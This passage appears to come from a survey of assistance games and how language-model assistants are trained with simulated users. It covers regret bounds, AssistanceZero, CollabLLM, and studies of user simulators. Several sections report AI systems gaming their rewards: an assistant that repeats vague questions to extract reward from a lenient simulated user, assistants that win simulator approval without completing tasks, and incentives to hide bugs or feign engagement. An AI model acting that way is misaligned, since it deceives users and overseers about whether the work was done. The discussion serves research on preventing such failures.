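Learning can fail altogether if an opponent chooses the human's preferences in response to what the players do. Suppose the assistant has to name the human's preference, but there is one fewer message than there are preferences. An opponent who knows the history of the game can always choose a preference that the players will get right at most half the time, because they can't coordinate their random choices. With N preferences, a fixed code chosen in hindsight would be right at least (N − 1)/N of the time. The players therefore earn at least (N − 2)/(2N) less per round than that code, a gap that is 1/6 with three preferences and approaches 1/2 as N grows. Regret therefore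 grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

People's preferences change in response to assistants, but rarely in the way that would confuse an assistant most. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of change, but it does not show that learning fails when people change their minds in ordinary ways. The proof also assumes that there are fewer possible messages than possible preferences, which may not be true of a language.

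### From a few buttons to a language

The algorithms run in time that is polynomial in the number of possible messages. When the messages are sentences, that number grows exponentially with their length, and so does the running time. For example, a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word messages and a billion three-word messages. The assistant in the T^(3/4) result also learns the meaning of each message separately, so what it learned from "two red bricks" would not help it understand "three red bricks". People understand new sentences because they know the words and how they combine, and this theory has no way to represent that knowledge.

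A large supply of messages does make the game easier in one respect. If messages don't affect the reward and there are at least as many messages as responses, every response can have its own message. It is then optimal for the human to name the response they want and for the AI to give it. Neither has to solve a maximum coverage problem, as in the help desk example once there was a third button.

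The players must agree on what the messages mean. With three buttons and three guides, there are six equally good codes. If the caller and the assistant each pick one at random, the caller gets the intended guide only a third of the time. A shared language settles most of these meanings in advance, so an assistant that understands English can skip much of the learning that these algorithms do.

Real requests differ from this easy case. The theory assumes that the human knows the reward for every response, but someone calling a help desk usually knows what is wrong without knowing which guide will fix it. A program can also have far more possible versions than there are one-line requests for it, so several versions must share a request, and it again matters which ones the assistant produces.

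The theory also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which it does not in the standard assistance game. A help desk could approximate this by checking whether the problem was fixed. For most requests, an assistant would have to rely on the user's opinion, which can be wrong in the ways that Lang and colleagues described. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a demanding algorithm that nobody uses to choose their words. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the results to long interactions about one preference, or to assistants with private information. Most conversations with an assistant involve at least one of these.

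### AssistanceZero

Worst-case results don't show how hard a typical game is. People's actual goals follow patterns, and a learning system can use those patterns without finding an optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an assistant that helps people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft.

Only the human can see the blueprint of the house, but both the human and the assistant can move around and place or break blocks. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The building area has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues say that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

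#### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

The researchers first kept the human model fixed and trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. PPO could easily learn to build a house when it knew the blueprint, but not to help someone else build one without knowing the blueprint.

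Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the assistant's inactivity to a noisy reward. Its score depended partly on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this changes the game in a dangerous way, because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

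#### Separating prediction from planning

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible continuations of the game, but this requires it to know the rewards and what will happen next. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on the human's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

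- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how much reward to expect from the current situation onwards;
- which block the human wants at each position;
- what the human will do next.

The planner picks a possible action for the assistant, samples a human response from the network's prediction, estimates the reward, and repeats this many times. The network then learns to choose the actions the search favoured. It also learns from the true blueprint and the human's actual moves, which are available during training.

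The network predicts each position separately, so it doesn't need to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Its belief about the goal consists of 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each position. This is enough to estimate the immediate reward because the score depends on one block at a time. If the network assigns a 70% probability that an empty position should contain stone, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

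The table shows how assistants performed with a simulated human on houses they had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by human | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, a version without memory made no net progress on the house, presumably because it couldn't combine clues from the human's earlier moves.

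#### Choosing a model of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Some learned only to maximise reward. Others imitated recordings of five people, who built alone in half of the 18 sessions and with an experienced player in the other half. A third group combined imitation with search, so the models acted like people but made fewer aimless moves. The table shows four of the eight. Lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what people did when building alone.

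| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with these models were the worst when tested with other human models. The imitation models predicted people best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Models that combined the two approaches were nearly as accurate, worked at close to human speed, and generally produced the best assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues used the combination for their main comparison.

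#### The study with people

The main alternative to AssistanceZero was an assistant trained in two stages, much as developers train language models. It first learned, without seeing the blueprint, to predict a simulated builder's moves, and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With this assistant, the simulated builder had to place or break 241 blocks, compared with 245 without an assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

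Sixteen people each built a house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

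The study is good evidence that an assistant trained in a large assistance game can help real people. It is weaker evidence that this kind of training beats imitation in general, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have been hard to apply to individual moves in Minecraft.

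People could communicate with AssistanceZero only through actions. If they wanted the walls one block lower, they had to break a block and let it work out why. A sentence could have conveyed the correction more directly, but specifying a whole house in words would still be impractical. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, giving each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses its own message would take messages of at least 134 words. With shorter requests, the assistant would still have to infer much of the design.

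Adding language would also remove two features that made the Minecraft game manageable. The network could predict a house block by block, and the program could score every move against the blueprint. A request for a less formal essay doesn't divide into independent parts, and there is no blueprint to check the result against. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could play the human's role and judge the result.

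## Training language models as players in the game

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero in Minecraft and also outlined a way to train language models in assistance games. Their method would replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and each part addresses a weakness of RLHF.

| Part of the game | In the recipe | Weakness of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Messages, which the players send in turn until the human ends the conversation | Raters judge one reply at a time, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it leads to |
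| Intent θ | A task description from a large collection, hidden from the assistant | The assistant has little reason to consider what else the user might want |
| Human | A language model that plays someone with that task, perhaps after further training on real chats | People score the assistant from outside instead of working with it |
| Reward | A second language model reads the description and judges whether the conversation got the task done | A rater who overlooks a mistake rewards it |

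Suppose an assistant writes a program with a bug and says it works. The simulated human may believe this and end the conversation, but a judge who knows the task can still give a low score. In a coding game where the intent is a set of tests, designers can hide some of the tests from the human, so the assistant gains by looking for bugs the human would never notice.

The judge can check only what is in the description. If a description of a trip leaves out noise, the assistant is not penalized for booking a room above a nightclub. The recipe makes the assistant uncertain about which description applies but treats the right one as complete. The writer of the descriptions therefore faces the same difficulty as the designer of the vacuum cleaner that dumped out its dirt.

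### How close existing training comes

By late 2026, several projects had put most of these parts together. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define their problem as an assistance game, but their REVOIR method prompts language models to reason about the game rather than training them in it. M R and colleagues train a model in a game with a hidden description, a simulated user and an informed judge, although they present it as a problem about the value of information. Their judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each missing detail, such as whether the car is red, which is easier than grading a whole result. But the reward counts only the missing details, so training would not penalize the assistant for dropping a detail that the user had stated.

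A simpler approach is to train the model to imitate good replies. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), an "oracle" assistant sees the simulated user's hidden state when writing replies, and a second model learns to produce those replies without seeing that state. This can teach the second model to pick up hints, but it is a poor way to teach it to ask questions, because the oracle already knows the user's intent and has no reason to ask.

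In the earlier example, two intents have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The oracle always chooses the right action. A model that imitates it without knowing the intent will choose the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%, so it will be right only 52% of the time. Asking first was worth 0.9. Reinforcement learning in the game avoids this problem because it rewards the model for results that it can achieve with what it knows.

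### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to choose replies according to the conversations they were likely to lead to. If h is the conversation so far, m a possible reply and f the rest of the conversation, the value of the reply is

MR(m | h, θ) = E_f[ R(h, m, f; θ) ],

which they call the *multiturn-aware reward*. The reward for a whole conversation is roughly

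R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement.

The task score compares the final result with a reference solution. The second term is a penalty for long conversations, capped at 1, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The engagement score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was.

To estimate the average over f, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce replies with higher values.

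One example shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but the function also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the complete but wrong program. A score based only on whether the code worked gave both replies zero, since one contained wrong code and the other contained none. The question scored clearly higher than the program only when the reward included the next few turns.

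In tests on document writing, rewards calculated from simulated future conversation also produced better assistants than the same reward terms applied only to the immediate reply. The improvement therefore depended on the simulation and not just on what the reward measured.

The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and one of the trained versions, all in conversation with simulated users.

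| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the better of the two untrained assistants. The task performance figure is an average of relative gains, and the absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity improved most, but the training reward directly included it.

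The engagement score in the reward also separates CollabLLM from an assistance game, because it doesn't depend on θ. An assistant can raise the score by seeming interested, whether or not the user gets what they want. The length penalty, by contrast, resembles the cost C in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' game, since it represents the user's effort.

After training on coding conversations, the model also asked for clarification more often on Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

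Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They gave the finished document at least 9 out of 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for users of the original model. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some users of CollabLLM said that it asked them to repeat things they had already told it. Every participant had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how the assistants compare for someone who wants a quick answer.

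### Who should play the human?

Language models trained as assistants are an odd choice for simulating users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that their training rewards thorough, well-organised and unambiguous replies, while people often put little effort into a message and refine their request as they go. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* notes that earlier research on games such as Overcooked, Hanabi and Minecraft found that the quality of the simulated human matters.

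In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters when training language models. Their training closely follows Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A simulated user with an intent taken from a summary of a real conversation talks to an assistant for up to five turns. Two language models that know the intent then score the conversation. Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user, keeping the starting assistant, judges and training method the same.

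They used four simulated users, all based on the same model with 14 billion parameters (14B):

- a model with instructions to role-play a person with the given intent;
- a role-playing model whose first message came from a real user;
- a role-playing model with a persona, such as someone impatient;
- a model that they had fine-tuned on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

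In the main test, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the starting assistant and 57.3% against the role-play-trained one. Both 95% confidence intervals were entirely above 50%.

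#### More realism and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a test that checks an assistant's next reply in a real conversation against a list of requirements. The starting assistant met 51.1% of the requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against starting assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play, 14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real first message, 14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
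| Role-play with personas, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fitted to real users, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fitted to real users, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fitted to real users, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

Real first messages and personas helped, but a larger and more capable role-playing model made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a person. A larger simulator trained to imitate real users did produce a better assistant, probably because it imitated them more accurately.

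The fitted simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. People's reactions during the conversation probably matter more when a task has no single correct answer.

#### Meeting unfamiliar users

The next table shows the judges' scores, out of 100, for assistants talking to different simulated users. The last row uses a second fitted simulator, which learned from later conversations with other assistants. No assistant had trained with it.

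| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In tests with only the basic role-playing user, assistants trained with that user appear to do as well as those trained with the fitted simulator. The same two assistants score almost ten points apart when tested with the second fitted simulator. In another comparison, an assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as conversations with the fitted simulator got longer.

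#### How much the result settles

WildBench and both fitted simulators draw on WildChat, which gives the assistant trained with the fitted simulator an advantage in those tests. The study with people is better evidence because its participants and tasks were new, and that assistant's lead was smaller there. But the only role-playing user in the study was the basic one, and adding personas might have closed part of the gap.

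Participants also compared single replies, so an assistant that asked a good question could lose the comparison before the question led to a better result, as it could in RLHF. The study therefore shows that people preferred the replies, but not that they ended up with better documents.

CollabLLM did help people, even though it was trained with a role-playing model as the user. Its different reward, its larger assistant, or the fact that participants judged whole conversations could explain the difference. M R and colleagues' image assistant also helped people after training with a role-playing user, but that user only had to answer factual questions about a description, which a model trained to be helpful can do well. Role-play is probably less adequate when the user has to react to a draft, lose patience or leave things out.

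### Learning to exploit the simulated human

An assistant trained to maximise its reward with a simulated human learns whatever works on that human, even if it would work on nobody else. Deng and colleagues first trained their questioner with a cooperative simulated user, instructed to reveal its goal gradually. When the questioner asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The questioner soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. It earned high rewards in training but did badly on harder tasks that required specific questions.

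Deng and colleagues solved this with a stricter user that answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or asked the model to be more specific. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. The model received a reward of −0.05 for asking the customer to confirm the choice of shoes, because the answer contained nothing new. It received 0.65 for asking how the customer wanted to pay, because the answer included the gift card number.

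The vague question was a best response to the first simulated user, who revealed more of their goal each time they heard "anything else?", so the fault lay in the human model. The stricter user is unrealistic in the opposite way, since many people would answer that question by mentioning something they had forgotten. An assistant trained only with strict users may never learn to ask open questions, which let people raise things the assistant hasn't thought of.

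Simulated users have other weaknesses that an assistant can learn to exploit during training. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that they tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, so the assistant can learn to win their approval without completing the task. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a language model's tendency to give the same typical responses when it plays a user, which leads the assistant to learn a narrow strategy that works on those responses. Sampling more varied responses raised success with unfamiliar simulated users by up to 9%. Training the assistant with a population of simulators that also kept learning raised it by up to 14%, and a study with people found a similar gain.

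A simulator trained to play the user also seems to work better than a powerful general model. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9B-parameter simulator that learned from human conversations and practised 13 realistic kinds of behaviour. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user in the test.

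Training does not always overfit an assistant to one user simulator. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports that its training method improved results with every simulated user tested. These users differed greatly, and one model played the user so strictly that it accepted almost nothing from the untrained assistants.

A simulator that is realistic at the start of training may become unrealistic, because it has learned how people respond to existing assistants and training produces an assistant that behaves differently. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tested this with 13 assistants for buying footwear. The simulators learned from conversations with nine of them and then talked to the other four. Simulators that didn't account for the assistant's behavior made different errors with different assistants, and the errors compounded from turn to turn. Suh and colleagues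 name this as a limitation of their approach and suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones.

### Simulated users that rate the assistant

A simulated user could also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator privately evaluates each reply before it writes the user's next message. It records what the user thinks and whether the assistant followed the instructions, and it rates the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Real users often keep such judgements to themselves. In the WildChat conversations the paper uses, about 14% of the labelled user turns contained criticism and about 1% contained praise.

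WildChat doesn't record what users were thinking, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer it from the conversations, then trained user simulators on the result. They compared the simulators' satisfaction ratings with those people gave in 909 other conversations. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40 for the trained simulators, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only told to play a user. The ratings are therefore informative, but they miss much of what makes people satisfied.

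Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5B assistant with different users and rewards and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-play | Outside judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-play | The user's own rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fitted to real users | Outside judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
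| Fitted, with private evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fitted, with private evaluations | The user's own rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Using the simulated user's own rating cut the computation by more than half. The differences in quality are too small to show which reward is better, because the trained assistants scored within 1.7 points of each other and repeated runs varied by up to about one point. The choice of simulator mattered less here than for Suh and colleagues. Naous and colleagues used a smaller assistant and began every conversation with a real user's message, which had improved role-play in the earlier study.

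This saving brings back one of the problems that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to solve. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to base the user's thoughts only on what a user could realistically notice. A simulated user that follows this pattern will be satisfied with a program whose bug is well hidden. As the simulated user reproduces people's judgement more accurately, it also reproduces more of their mistakes, so the assistant can gain more from hiding errors.

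Ratings from users and from outside judges suit different parts of the conversational assistance game. A user can judge well whether a conversation was tiresome, which belongs to the cost C. A judge who knows the user's intent and can run the program is better placed to assess whether the task got done, which belongs to the goal reward G. The outside judge in Naous and colleagues' experiment scored each reply from the conversation history, so the results don't show how the simulated user's ratings would compare with such a judge's.

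### Does the model itself stay uncertain?

All these methods reward an assistant for what it does. Rohin Shah has objected that this does not determine how the resulting model works. Shah considers assistance games a very good framework, but doubts that they would make advanced AI safe if that AI is built by scaling up deep learning.

The designer of an explicit planner programs in a belief about what the user wants and a rule for updating it. Deep learning instead searches through possible programs for one that earns a high reward. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, the program it finds would itself have to keep track of what the user might want and narrow this down from evidence. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs could behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them would reason in this way.

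Suppose one model estimates how likely each intent is and asks when the answer could change its choice, while another always asks about the first missing detail and then does whatever the reply suggests. If every simulated user gives one clear and honest answer, the two models earn the same reward. But when a real user gives an answer that contradicts the original request, the first model has a reason to ask again, while the second carries on.

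Suh and colleagues' results show that this kind of divergence happens, at least in behaviour. Two of their assistants did equally well with the basic role-playing user but very differently with an unfamiliar one. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a model also earned the reward by asking vague questions, without learning what the designers intended.

Laidlaw and colleagues' argument for the recipe relies on incentives and doesn't require the model to reason in any particular way. In an assistance POMDP, a belief is useful only because it helps the assistant choose actions. Two assistants that send the same messages in every possible conversation serve the user equally well, whatever happens inside them. To earn a high reward, a model must also capture much of the information a belief would contain. If two conversations call for different actions, a model that can't tell them apart must sometimes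 choose wrongly and lose reward.

This reply is convincing for situations that are common in training but much weaker for rare ones. Suppose a kind of misunderstanding comes up once in 100,000 conversations and handling it badly loses one point. A model that always handles it badly loses only 0.00001 points per conversation on average, which is too little for training to correct reliably. If the same mistake could delete a company's records in real use, the average reward is weak evidence of whether the assistant is safe. Designers can include more such cases in training, but only the ones they think of.

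Building an explicit belief into the system helps only partly. AssistanceZero predicts the human's goal separately, but it did just as well without its planner, so its choices can also come directly from a learned policy. People can inspect REVOIR's list of possible intents, but Shah's question still applies to the language model that proposes and scores them.

One kind of experiment could help decide how much the objection matters. It would change the game in ways that training did not cover and check whether the assistant's behaviour changes as the value of information predicts. The assistant should ask more when mistakes become more serious, and less when the user's answers become unreliable. The existing evidence is mixed. Berant and colleagues' model responded sensibly to penalties for asking that it had not seen in training, but M R and colleagues' assistant asked too few questions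 when it could decide for itself when to stop. Most tests with unfamiliar simulators are less demanding because they change only how the user talks.

Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a goal, as Deng and colleagues do in their reward. During training, the probability their model assigned to the true goal before an answer stayed roughly level, while the gap between the probabilities before and after the answer tended to widen. This suggests that the model improved by getting more useful answers. The same measurement could show whether a model lowers the probability of its best guess when an answer contradicts it, including in situations unlike those in training.

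A model could make such predictions when prompted but ignore them when it acts. To test this, researchers could look for an estimate of the user's intent in the model's internal activity, alter it, and see whether the model's questions and actions change to match. If they did, even in unfamiliar situations, Shah's objection would be much weaker. If the model behaved well but nothing inside it worked like an estimate of the intent, its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it would act in untested cases.
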